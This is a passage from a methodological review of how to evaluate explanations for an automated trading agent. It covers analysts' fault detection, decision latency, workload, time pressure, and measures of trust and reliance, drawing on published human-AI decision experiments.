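Analysts could also search the agent's history themselves, for example by looking up every sale that followed a jump in volatility. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) gave people with some background in AI a tool for finding clips of an agent's behaviour that matched their queries. They identified faulty behaviour better than people who saw a fixed selection of clips. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five of an agent's developers and designers started their search just before sudden drops in its estimated chance of winning. This is a sensible starting point, but it would miss a corrupted feed that leaves the agent's estimates looking normal.

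### Errors in explained credit decisions

The largest relevant experiment in finance involved consumers and a simple credit model. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each of five applications. Two decisions were correct, and three were wrongful rejections. In one rejection, the algorithm had used false data about a debt-collection account. In another, it had relied only on debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and other favourable data. In the third, it had not considered relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

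One group saw an overview of all the available data. Another saw only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. A third group saw those features along with details about the data, and a fourth also saw the algorithm's decision rule.

| Judged correctly | Data overview | Features | Data and features | Data, features and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
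| False data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Almost everyone caught the false data, but people who learned more about the algorithm's logic were worse at catching errors in that logic. They challenged the correct rejection about as often as people who learned less, so a general reluctance to challenge decisions doesn't alone explain the difference. If that rejection serves as the normal case, d′ for detecting the reliance on one feature falls from about 2.3 with the data overview to 1.7 with the rule. These values are rough because there was only one application of each type. Confidence moved in the opposite direction, with 72% of the data-overview group feeling confident about challenging wrong decisions, compared with 76% to 78% of the others.

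Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the algorithm's logic check whether it was followed and forget to ask whether it was sound. The experiment did not test this directly, but its results are consistent with the suggestion. Adding the decision rule to an otherwise identical explanation lowered detection of the system's reliance on one feature by 12 percentage points.

This is a concern for surrogate trees, which consist of such rules. An analyst who reads that the agent holds 7% of Alder when volatility exceeds 30% might confirm that volatility is 35% and approve the sale. The high detection rate for false data probably would not carry over to trading. Participants could see the applicant's true record next to the data that the algorithm had used, whereas an analyst with a broken feed may have only a price chart that shows too little movement.

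The participants were also lay people who had received no training, and most of the decisions they judged were wrong. Professional analysts might question a rule more readily because they have their own views about risk. The right answers are open to dispute because they came from the researchers' simplified model of who would miss a payment. A cautious lender might reasonably reject someone with a debt-collection record and a high income. Scoring trades in a synthetic market would avoid this problem.

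### Analysts who never notice

The participants in these experiments knew to look for errors, or at least that errors were possible. At work, a data feed can break without warning. A trading study should therefore begin with a long run of normal trades and plant a fault before anyone has mentioned faults. Each analyst can provide only one such observation, because after noticing a fault, or answering questions about it, they will watch for others. If 40% of analysts notice the first fault without explanations and 60% notice it with them, a study needs about 97 analysts in each group to detect the difference with 80% power, and few firms could supply that many.

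An average hit rate can also hide the fact that some analysts notice nothing. A rate of 70% could mean that every analyst catches 14 of 20 faults, or that 70% of analysts catch all of them and the rest catch none. The difference is important to a fund with one analyst on duty. Researchers should publish each analyst's results, and should count a feed that stays broken for 50 trades as one fault that the analyst either noticed or missed. If the average time to detection included only the analysts who noticed the fault, it would leave out the worst failures.

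An analyst who does not mention an odd volatility figure may still have seen it and decided that it was unimportant. The experimenter can ask at the end whether anything seemed unusual, and only then offer a list of possible faults that includes some that never occurred. If analysts claim to have noticed the invented faults too, their other claims deserve less weight.

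## Measuring decision latency and workload

A study also has to measure how long analysts take, because noticing the faulty volatility figure a minute after approving the sale of Alder is too late. Decision latency is the time from a defined event to the analyst's recorded decision, and choosing a different starting event can reverse the result.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The clock for decision latency could start when the market moves, when an alert sounds, when the proposed trade appears or when the explanation appears. It could stop when the analyst approves the trade, overrides it or halts the agent. In an invented example, the explanation takes eight seconds to compute.

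| Seconds after the market moved | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sounds | 4 | 4 |
| Proposed trade appears | 6 | 6 |
| Explanation appears | – | 14 |
| Analyst records a decision | 36 | 41 |

If the experimenter starts the clock when the trade is proposed, the analyst takes 35 seconds with the explanation and 30 without it. If the clock starts when the screen is complete, the time with the explanation falls to 27 seconds, and the explanation appears to save three seconds. The proposed trade is the better starting point for comparing formats, because every group sees one and the result includes the computing time. To work out what a delay costs the fund, the experimenter should start the clock at the market event.

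Decision latency measured from the market event includes the time the analyst takes to notice the event. In *Usability and visual attention distribution with complex, dynamic computer systems*, Ognjanovic and Hölscher describe the typical trader's workplace as several screens of live information, from which traders pick out what seems relevant to them. An experiment that shows one trade on one screen leaves out this search.

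Reading time is harder to isolate, because people read and decide at the same time. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, logged how long people inspected explanations of security alerts. Her 24 participants, half security analysts and half students, judged four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation. They spent 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting counterfactuals, yet took only 2.8 seconds longer in total than with a simple display of the AI's confidence. Some of the inspection probably replaced time they would otherwise have spent on the alert, so subtracting reading time from the total would not isolate deciding time.

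When an analyst escalates a trade, the analyst's measured time ends, but the trade still waits for a decision. Researchers should report the analyst's own time and the trade's total wait separately, because most of the time saved by the model's score in the later fraud experiment came from fewer escalations.

Delays also build up when trades queue. Suppose trades reach an analyst at random, one every $a$ seconds on average, and each takes $s$ seconds to handle on average. In the simplest queueing model, which assumes that handling times vary widely, the average time from arrival to decision is

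$$T = \frac{s}{1 - s/a}$$

When one trade arrives each minute and takes 40 seconds to handle, $T$ is two minutes. If an explanation adds ten seconds of reading per trade, $T$ rises to five minutes. An experiment that presents trades one at a time would measure only the ten-second increase.

### Analysing decision times

Most decisions are quick, but a few take much longer. Suppose an analyst decides ten trades in 12, 14, 15, 18, 20, 25, 28, 34, 40 and 240 seconds. The mean is 44.6 seconds, although nine of the ten decisions took less. Researchers usually analyse the logarithms of the times to reduce the influence of the longest ones. Here the average logarithm corresponds to 27 seconds. If two groups' average logarithms differ by 0.2, typical decisions in the slower group take about 22% longer, because $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The results should still include the ordinary mean, since the cost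 of waiting depends on the total time.

*Watch out for Bears* (Ding, Gonçalves and Speekenbrink, 2025) used mixed models to analyse the logarithms of decision times in three online experiments on lay people. In the third, 120 participants watched a stock price move in real time. Half judged whether it was more likely to rise or fall, and the other half decided whether to buy the stock or sell it short, with the same payoffs. The group that traded took longer to decide (p = 0.023), with no significant difference in accuracy. Decision times from tasks outside finance may therefore underestimate how long people take to decide on trades.

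Ding and colleagues dropped the trials in which nobody responded before the limit. Together with implausibly fast responses, these made up about 1% of trials in the third experiment, so dropping them can hardly have affected the results. Dropping such trials could matter a great deal in a study of explanations. Suppose analysts have 60 seconds per trade. Without explanations, they decide 95 of 100 trades, in 35 seconds on average. With explanations, they decide only 80, in 32 seconds on average. If the undecided trades are dropped, explanations appear to speed up decisions by three seconds, although analysts left four times as many trades undecided when they had them.

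Statisticians call the undecided trades censored, because all anyone knows is that the decision would have taken more than 60 seconds. If $S(t)$ is the share of trades still undecided after $t$ seconds, the average time spent within the limit is

$$\int_0^{60} S(t)\,dt$$

This comes to 36.3 seconds without explanations and 37.6 with them. If trades drop out at different times, for instance because the market closes, the Kaplan–Meier method can estimate $S(t)$:

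$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of decisions made at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of trades still waiting just before $t_i$. The method assumes that trades drop out for reasons unrelated to how long the decision would have taken. This usually holds when the market closes, but not when an analyst gives up on a difficult trade.

Speed is also a poor measure without accuracy, because anyone can decide in a second by approving everything. Rajhans reported both, along with a workload rating out of 100. Her hybrid explanation showed the AI's confidence and let people open a written rationale.

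| | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Mean time | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

Combining speed and accuracy into one score would hide the choice a firm has to make between faster decisions and fewer errors. Participants made about 2.6 correct decisions a minute with both the written rationale and the hybrid, but they were wrong 29% of the time with the written rationale and 18% with the hybrid.

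The differences in accuracy are less certain than the reported significance (p < .001) suggests. With four alerts per format, each person's score moved in steps of 25 points, and chance alone would make it vary by about 20 points. The published test statistic implies unexplained variation of only about nine points, which is unusual but could happen if nearly everyone found the same alerts difficult. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the results preliminary. She included no group without explanations, so the study can't show whether any of the four formats saved time.

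### What a delay costs

Suppose a $10 million position loses 2 basis points, or $2,000, a minute while an analyst decides what to do. At that rate, the 16-second delay that TreeSHAP added in the later fraud experiment would cost about $533.

Few trades are this urgent. A stock that fell by 2 basis points a minute would lose almost 8% in a trading day. For most proposed trades, the expected price change over 16 seconds is close to zero, though the actual change may be large. At an annualised volatility of 35%, the $5 million of Alder would typically gain or lose about $2,900 in that time. The experimenter should therefore use the simulator's expected values to calculate the cost of delays, as for decisions.

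A delay can also save more money than it costs. In the earlier example, approving the sale of Alder based on the false volatility figure cost the fund about 2 basis points, or $20,000. An explanation that costs $533 per trade is worthwhile if it prevents a mistake of that size in at least one trade in 37. When the position isn't losing money, the delay costs little more than the analyst's time.

Ideally, an explanation slows analysts down only when something is wrong. If one trade in ten is faulty, an explanation that adds 20 seconds to the review of each faulty trade and nothing to normal ones adds two seconds on average. So does an explanation that adds two seconds to every review, but only in the first case does the extra time go to the trades that need it. Researchers should therefore report latency separately for faulty and normal trades. They should also report sensitivity, because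 an analyst can spend an extra 20 seconds on a faulty trade and still miss the fault.

### Agents too fast for approval

Some agents trade too fast for anyone to approve each order, so people can only supervise them and decide whether to let them continue, restrict them or halt them. The relevant latency then runs from the start of a fault to the halt. If an agent sends 50 orders a second, an alert arrives five seconds after a fault starts and the analyst takes another 20 seconds to halt the agent, it will have sent 1,250 orders in that time.

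The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) regulates parts of this process for investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Article 16 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event and a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible after an alert, which can include an orderly withdrawal from the market. The companion regulation for trading venues also sets a five-second limit, on the grounds that alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective.

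The five-second limit applies only to the alert, not to the response of the person who receives it. An experiment that starts timing at the alert could therefore miss up to five seconds of a fault, or about $167 on the $10 million position. The stopping time is also ambiguous, because cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades. The experimenter should record both when the agent stops sending orders and when the fund has closed the unwanted position.

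According to the text on Better Regulation, Article 16 also requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function that can challenge the trader to monitor it in real time. A realistic study of supervision might therefore need pairs of participants, and the time they spend disagreeing would be part of the latency. A supervisor also has little use for an explanation of one order among 1,250, and would probably find a summary of how the agent's recent trading differs from its usual trading more helpful.

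### Workload

Workload is the mental effort a task demands compared with what the person can spare. It can confound a comparison of explanations. If analysts with explanations happen to work on a volatile morning, with more alerts to handle, their decisions may be slower because of the market. But explanations can also add to workload, because a crowded panel takes effort to read.

Random assignment keeps a volatile morning in the market from biasing the comparison, provided that both groups face similar conditions. Reading effort is part of the explanation's effect, so the experimenter should not adjust for workload ratings when estimating the overall effect on decisions. If an explanation causes mistakes by tiring people, comparing only equally tired people would hide that harm.

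Researchers most often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they did. The original version also weights the six ratings by importance. As *Synthetic TLX* (2026) explains, many researchers now skip the weights, which take time to collect and bring no clear benefit.

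Workload scores from different studies are often not comparable. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), on teams of people and machines, uses seven-point scales. *NeuroViz* (2026), on a tool for visualising how neural networks learn, averages only four of the six ratings and reports a workload of 1.68, which can't be meaningfully compared with Rajhans's scores out of 100. In some versions, people also rate how successful they were, with high ratings meaning success, so researchers have to reverse that scale before averaging.

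Analysts fill in the NASA-TLX after the task, when they may not remember which part was demanding. Giving it after every ten trades or so would help. A secondary task measures load as it happens. For example, analysts could press a key whenever they hear a tone, while giving priority to the trades. If they respond more slowly with an explanation on screen, they probably have less attention to spare. The tones add some load, so every group should hear them.

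Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, 20 of them on explanations. They report that showing several types of explanation at once increased cognitive load and slowed people down. The evidence is limited, because each effect rests on one 2024 paper about visual tasks, and Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada wrote both papers. The review's search also required trust-related terms, so it could easily have missed studies that measured only time or workload. In Rajhans's experiment, the hybrid was less demanding than the counterfactual alone, perhaps because its rationale stayed hidden until people opened it. The effort an explanation takes may therefore matter more than the number of explanations.

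The experimenter can separate the effects of workload and explanations by varying both. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had either a simple or a complex conversation with a chatbot, and the researchers used the NASA-TLX to check that the complex one was more demanding. In a trading study, analysts could manage a second portfolio during half of the trades. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 75% to 82% when analysts have one portfolio, but lower it from 70% to 68% when they have two. Reporting only the average gain of 2.5 points would hide the drop in accuracy when analysts are busy.

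### Decisions under time pressure

A deadline can increase workload, but it also limits what people have time to check. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked lay people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. The AI's recommendations scored 70% on average, with half marks for a medicine that worked but was not the best. In the larger of two experiments, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timers, while others had one countdown for the session and a 60-second countdown for each alien.

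| Without timers → with timers | Time per alien | Score | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 s | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice shown first | 76 → 41 s | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79 → 55 s | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the advice first, the timers nearly halved their decision time and barely changed their scores, but people followed bad advice significantly more often (p = 0.008). The small change in scores is a poor guide to the risk in trading, because one missed fault can cost more than many quick approvals save.

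Answering before seeing the advice slowed participants down under time pressure. But among the half who followed bad advice most often, accuracy on hard questions was 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The other half did about equally well either way. Swaroop and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory, so it needs a separate test. A trading firm could try asking analysts for their own view before revealing the agent's trade, but only when the agent is uncertain or the market is unusual.

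Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, set separate time limits for people to form their own answer and then to weigh the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer to weigh its suggestion, which seems to contradict Swaroop and colleagues. One explanation is that people who run out of time keep the answer they already have in front of them. In Cao and colleagues' tasks that was their own answer, but for people who saw the advice first it was the AI's. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered first also followed bad advice slightly more under time pressure.

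An analyst reviewing a proposed trade sees the agent's answer first, so time pressure will probably lead to more approvals. The effect also depends on what happens when time runs out. If the trade goes ahead automatically, an undecided analyst has in effect approved it. An experiment should use the same default as the firm it imitates.

The effect of time pressure can also depend on the type of explanation. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw no explanation, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third read a rationale from ChatGPT, which could have written one for either answer. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They averaged 20 seconds, compared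 with 30 in the other conditions, so they hurried more than they had to. Those with written rationales became worse both at accepting correct advice and at rejecting incorrect advice (p < .01 for each, without correction for multiple tests). A fuller statistical model confirmed only the second effect. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews, so the study exaggerates the harm that time pressure would do with a good trading agent.

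On longer tasks, whether AI helps can depend on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. With 10 minutes, people who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began without one, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. Analysts writing up a trade for a risk committee might show the same reversal, so findings from a study with generous deadlines could be wrong for a busy desk.

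Time pressure may also affect decisions by changing how much risk people accept. Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* summarises a meta-analysis of 83 papers, which found more risk-taking in studies that compared a deadline with no deadline than in studies that compared a tight deadline with a looser one. A hurried analyst might keep 12% of the fund in Alder because they tolerate more risk, regardless of the explanation. The experimenter should therefore also vary the deadline in the group without explanations.

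Each analyst should also work under only one deadline. In Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment, which had 159 participants, timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes, and people who had worked with a timer kept much of their speed after it was removed. Each analyst can still use two explanation formats under the same deadline, which preserves most of the statistical advantage of testing both formats on the same people.

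## Measuring trust and reliance

An analyst who approves the sale of Alder may trust the agent, may be short of time, or may have wanted to sell anyway. The approval looks the same in all three cases, so researchers measure attitudes and behaviour separately. Stated trust is what analysts say in a questionnaire about how competent and dependable the agent is. Reliance is measured from their behaviour, such as whether they follow or override a recommendation, let the agent trade without review, or pay for its advice. Reliance is appropriate when analysts follow the agent where it is right and override it where it is wrong.

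People can trust a system highly and still rely on it poorly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and argues that trust ratings don't reveal it. People who trust a very accurate system will usually decide correctly, but only because the system is usually right. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so researchers have hardly tried these measures on professionals.

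### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. It also counts every case in which the analyst would have made the same choice without the agent. *Explain To Decide* (2023) raises this objection even to counting how often people follow correct advice, because a match may be a mere overlap. The switch fraction avoids the problem by asking for a first answer before revealing the recommendation:

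$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the recommendation}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

$$\text{Switching} = \frac{\text{first answers changed to match the recommendation}}{\text{first answers that differed from it}}$$

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both and restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the first answer and the advice differed. Researchers should state the denominator, because dividing by all decisions gives a lower figure for the same behaviour.

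For portfolio weights, an analyst can move part of the way towards the agent. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes weight of advice, which measures how far people shift an estimate towards the advice they receive:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

If an analyst first chooses to hold 11% of the fund in Alder, the agent then proposes 7%, and the analyst settles on 9%, the weight of advice is 0.5. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice and erratic when the two are close. For example, an analyst who moves from 7.5% to 6.5% after the same advice scores 2. The measure also does not reflect whether the advice was good. If the volatility feed is broken, an analyst who keeps their first answer may be making the best decision.

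Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. At work, however, analysts see the proposed trade immediately, and an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that answering first can change how often people follow bad advice. A trading study could instead use its data-only group to estimate how often analysts would choose the agent's trade without seeing it. This estimate would apply to the group as a whole, not to any one analyst.

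### More agreement, but no more correct decisions

In an invented example, an analyst makes 40 buy-or-sell decisions using recommendations from an agent that is right in 28 of them, then makes an equivalent set in which the agent also explains its recommendations. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a correct decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
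|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 22 of 28 (79%) | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 5 of 12 (42%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Agreement | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| Correct decisions | 29 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The explanations changed eight decisions, four for the better and four for the worse. This is visible only when the results are split by whether the agent was right. Agreement rises by 20 points, which a developer might present as a success, while overall accuracy stays the same, which might suggest that the explanations did nothing. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the first two rows, falls slightly, from about 1.0 to 0.8. The explanations made the analyst more likely to accept recommendations but no better at telling good ones from bad ones.

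The effect of explanations on accuracy depends on how often the agent is right. If the analyst followed right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as in the study, but the agent were right 90% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy from 77% to 86%. If the agent were right half the time, they would lower it from 68% to 59%. The two effects cancel here because the agent is right 70% of the time. A firm therefore can't expect the same gain as a study found, because its own agent may be right more or less often. To estimate the gain, it should combine its own agent's accuracy with the rates at which analysts follow right and wrong recommendations.

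With only 12 wrong recommendations in each set, chance could easily have produced the change from 5 to 9 (p = 0.21). If following a wrong recommendation costs the fund three times as much as overriding a right one, the explanations did harm even though the number of correct decisions stayed the same.

Recording the analyst's first answers, before the agent's recommendations are shown, would add more detail. Suppose 26 of those answers are correct, and the analyst's answers disagree with 10 of the agent's right recommendations and 8 of its wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that cover those 18 disagreements. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that the analyst corrects after a right recommendation. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that the analyst keeps after a wrong recommendation.

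| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 5 of 18 (28%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 7 of 8 (88%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Of the 22 correct recommendations the analyst followed without explanations, 18 matched what the analyst already thought. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also uses these two measures, and reliance counts as appropriate only if both are high. Neither measure counts the four cases in which the analyst and the agent made the same mistake, although the fund loses money on those too.

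### A financial adviser at a lemonade stand

The best-known experiment on explained financial advice measured adoption rather than appropriate reliance. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) recruited 449 US lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, not counting 65 excluded for finishing implausibly fast. Each participant ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days. Every morning they saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, then decided how many cups to make. Unsold cups were worthless, and each coin was worth two US cents.

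From day 3, an adviser recommended a number after players had chosen their own, and players could press a button to switch to it. Everyone received advice of the same quality, but the label differed between five groups. One group was told that the advice came from a human expert and another that it came from an algorithm, with no explanation. The other three were told that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands. Of these three, one was told nothing more, one was also told that the algorithm used the player's previous sales and market demand, and one was also told that it was 90% certain.

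| Day | What had changed | Players who took the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | First advice | 60% |
| 7 | Four days of perfect advice | 85.5% |
| 8 | The adviser had failed the day before | 61% |
| 10 | Two more days of good advice | 66% |
| 11 | Players could let the adviser decide | 94% |
| 14 | Advice was no longer free | 77% |

The wording influenced players most when they had little experience with the adviser. On day 3, 73% took advice that came with the 90% figure, compared with an average of 57% for the other algorithm labels. By day 7, that group took the advice less often than the group given no explanation, perhaps because "90 percent certainty" is less impressive from an adviser that has never been wrong.

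After the failure, adoption fell by 41% among players with no explanation, but only by 21% among those shown the 90% figure and 16% among those shown the list of features. These reductions are relative to each group's adoption on day 7, which was lower in the group shown the 90% figure. When Ben David and colleagues compared adoption on day 8, controlling for age, gender and questionnaire scores, the advantage of both explanations over no explanation was significant only at the 10% level.

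Players may not have had good reason to lose any confidence. The forecast on day 7 was sunny, and sunny days brought demand for 8 to 10 cups, so the recommendation to make 10 was close to the best choice. But it rained, and nobody bought any. The adviser then gave perfect advice again, so players who ignored it lost money, and the labels that kept players following it helped. The same labels might also have kept players following an adviser that had really broken.

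The explanations had little to do with how the game produced its advice. On the good days, it set the advice equal to that day's demand, so explanations that cited past data and previous sales were closer to placebos than to real explanations. Players still offered an average of 1.77 coins (3.5 cents) to keep the explained advice, compared with 1.01 coins (2 cents) to keep the algorithm's unexplained advice. These sums are tiny, but the difference shows that willingness to pay can rise without any improvement in the advice or any true information about it.

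The jump to 94% on day 11 also shows why delegation needs a separate measure. Players who let the adviser decide never saw its recommendation, so they could not have rejected a bad one. A trading study should record whether an analyst approved a trade after looking at it or had switched on automatic approval, because only an analyst who looks at a trade has a chance to catch a fault.

### Following an adviser that is often wrong

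Two experiments from 2026 included enough wrong advice to measure what the lemonade game could not. Both asked lay people to judge the prices of used cars. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people decided whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. A language model gave advice that was right for 12 cars and wrong for 4. Half the participants also read its reasons.

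Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice about equally often, 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. Their accuracy rose by about three percentage points (one-sided p = 0.025), and the researchers count this as support for explanations because they had registered the prediction in advance. But accuracy rose because people followed the AI more, and they did not get detectably better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, while anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 75%.

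The researchers also varied whether people saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. With the separate verdicts, people followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The change came from cases where the two verdicts agreed, which people seem to have taken as confirmation. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. An analyst could make the same mistake when several indicators point towards selling Alder, especially if they all depend on the same faulty feed.

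*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, *Decision Support Systems*, 2026) used a much less reliable adviser. The AI model was 98% accurate, so the researchers corrupted some of its inputs until it was right only half the time. The 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. Participants received no feedback.

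After seeing the advice, participants changed an average of 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones. The advice therefore reduced the number of correct decisions by about 0.4 per participant. These are counts rather than rates, so people whose first answers were mostly right had more opportunities to make a harmful change.

Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to work out when the explanations did harm. People who saw SHAP scores found the AI more transparent. The more transparent people found it, the more they tended to think it competent and hold it responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with making harmful changes more often. But among people with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes. An explanation might therefore help someone who uses it to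 check the answer, but harm someone who takes it as a sign that the AI is competent and can bear the responsibility.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and participants rated trust and responsibility after the task. Someone who had changed many answers might have said the AI was responsible, which would produce the same association. Ratings of trust and transparency were also closely correlated (0.77), which makes their effects hard to separate.

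The direct comparison also gives weaker evidence of harm than the model does. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly (0.105) with the number of harmful changes. People who saw explanations made about 0.3 more such changes each over the twelve cars, a difference that chance could produce (p = 0.14). The experiment gives a reason to worry about feature attribution but does not show that SHAP made decisions worse on average. Like Haduong and Smith's study, it may also overstate the harm, because its AI was wrong half the time.

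*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) takes a more hopeful view, but acknowledges that most earlier experiments had not found that explanations reduce overreliance. Later evidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis found that feature-based explanations had no effect on appropriate reliance, but that methods that make people think before accepting advice, such as requiring them to answer first, had better results. They also report that people follow wrong advice less often when being right is worth much more than the effort of checking. An analyst risking a client's money has more reason to check than someone guessing the price of a stranger's car, provided there is time.

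### Satisfaction and the quality of an explanation

Researchers often ask whether people liked an explanation, which is easier than finding out whether it helped. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that this is a poor test because most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality. They gave online workers up to ten chess puzzles for practice, with an AI agent recommending moves. One group saw only the move, a second also saw a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third also saw an explanation it could learn from, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved up to five puzzles without help.

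The useful explanations led to better test scores than the placebos did (0.129 against 0.102 on a scale that rewards speed and few mistakes, p = 0.024). The group with no explanations scored 0.110, which was not significantly different from the score of the group with useful ones. The researchers had excluded 44% of test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, and these exclusions could have affected the groups differently.

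Satisfaction did not rise with explanations, contrary to the paper's summary. The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the agent (p = 0.851) or the practice (p = 0.504), and the group without explanations may have been slightly more satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations were annoying because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They treat the lack of a difference between placebos and useful explanations as support for their view. But with about 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed smaller ones.

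The result is still a reason for caution about ratings, but not the one given in the summary. Participants learned more from the useful explanations than from the placebos, yet rated them no higher. Earlier research better supports the original claim. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of its quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) cites an experiment in which people followed an AI's recommendations more often when they came with explanations, even ones with random content. A study that measured only how often analysts followed the agent could therefore mistake a placebo effect for a benefit.

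### What questionnaires are good for

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people. Their answers are also somewhat related to what they do. In the lemonade game, players with above-average trust scores were more likely to take the advice on days 8 and 10, after the adviser had failed. Players who thought well of the explanations were more likely to take the advice on day 3. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI also used its explanations more often in their decisions, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation in use.

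Neither result shows that a questionnaire can predict adoption. The lemonade players filled in the questionnaire after the game, when those who had followed the adviser and earned money had good reason to say they trusted it. Trust scores were also unrelated to adoption on the other days that Ben David and colleagues analysed. To test whether trust predicts adoption in a trading study, researchers should ask analysts about their trust before the first decision, or halfway through, and then record their later decisions.

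Written comments can explain behaviour that numbers only describe. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distrusted the AI when its decision contradicted the evidence. An analyst might write that the panel leaves out trading costs, or that nobody on the desk understands the bars. The developer could fix either problem, but a switch fraction would not have revealed it. Stated trust also matters to a firm in its own right. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) points out that nobody would want an explanation that increased reliance while users said they did not trust the system.

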